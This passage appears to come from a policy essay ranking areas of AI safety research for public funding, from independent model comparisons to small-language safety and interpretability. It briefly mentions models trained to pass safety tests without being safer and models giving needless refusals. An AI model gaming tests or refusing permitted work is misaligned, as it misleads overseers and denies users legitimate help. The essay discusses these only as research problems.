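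2. Independent comparisons of models and studies of harm to users. Labs have reason to avoid this research, so nearly all of it would be additional. A public institute should run the comparisons, and university researchers should study users with a legal right to the necessary records, subject to privacy rules. Without that right, more money would achieve little. An institute could also come under political pressure, or go easy on labs whose cooperation it needs.

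3. How people use AI in hospitals, schools and offices. The findings are easy to copy and benefit users more than labs. A levy on large users, with matching money from government, could pay for field trials and a shared record of incidents. Advice may go out of date when a new model appears, and hospitals may not report mistakes unless the law protects them from being sued over the report.

4. The middle steps between theory and training. Britain already pays for theory, but labs may be unable to use it without this work, the AI equivalent of pre-breeding. A public institute with its own computing power could turn promising theorems into methods and try them on successively larger models. The work might come too late, or labs might ignore the methods because they make models less useful. Some of it could also make models more capable without making them safer.

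5. Safety for speakers of small languages. The number of people affected is large, and labs earn little from many of them. A public collection of tests by native speakers should come first, followed by purchase commitments for models that pass. This ranks below the others because better general training may solve much of the problem anyway. Labs could also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer in real conversations.

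6. Basic research on interpretability. Labs already do a great deal, but they may concentrate on faults in current products. Small grants with computing credits could support attempts to understand models more fully, using weights that anyone can download. The main danger is paying universities for work that a lab will finish first with better models.

7. Training on human feedback, fewer factual errors and fewer needless refusals. These matter to many people, but customers already pay for them. A government should fund such work only for users whom the market serves badly, and even then it may end up paying for improvements that were coming anyway.
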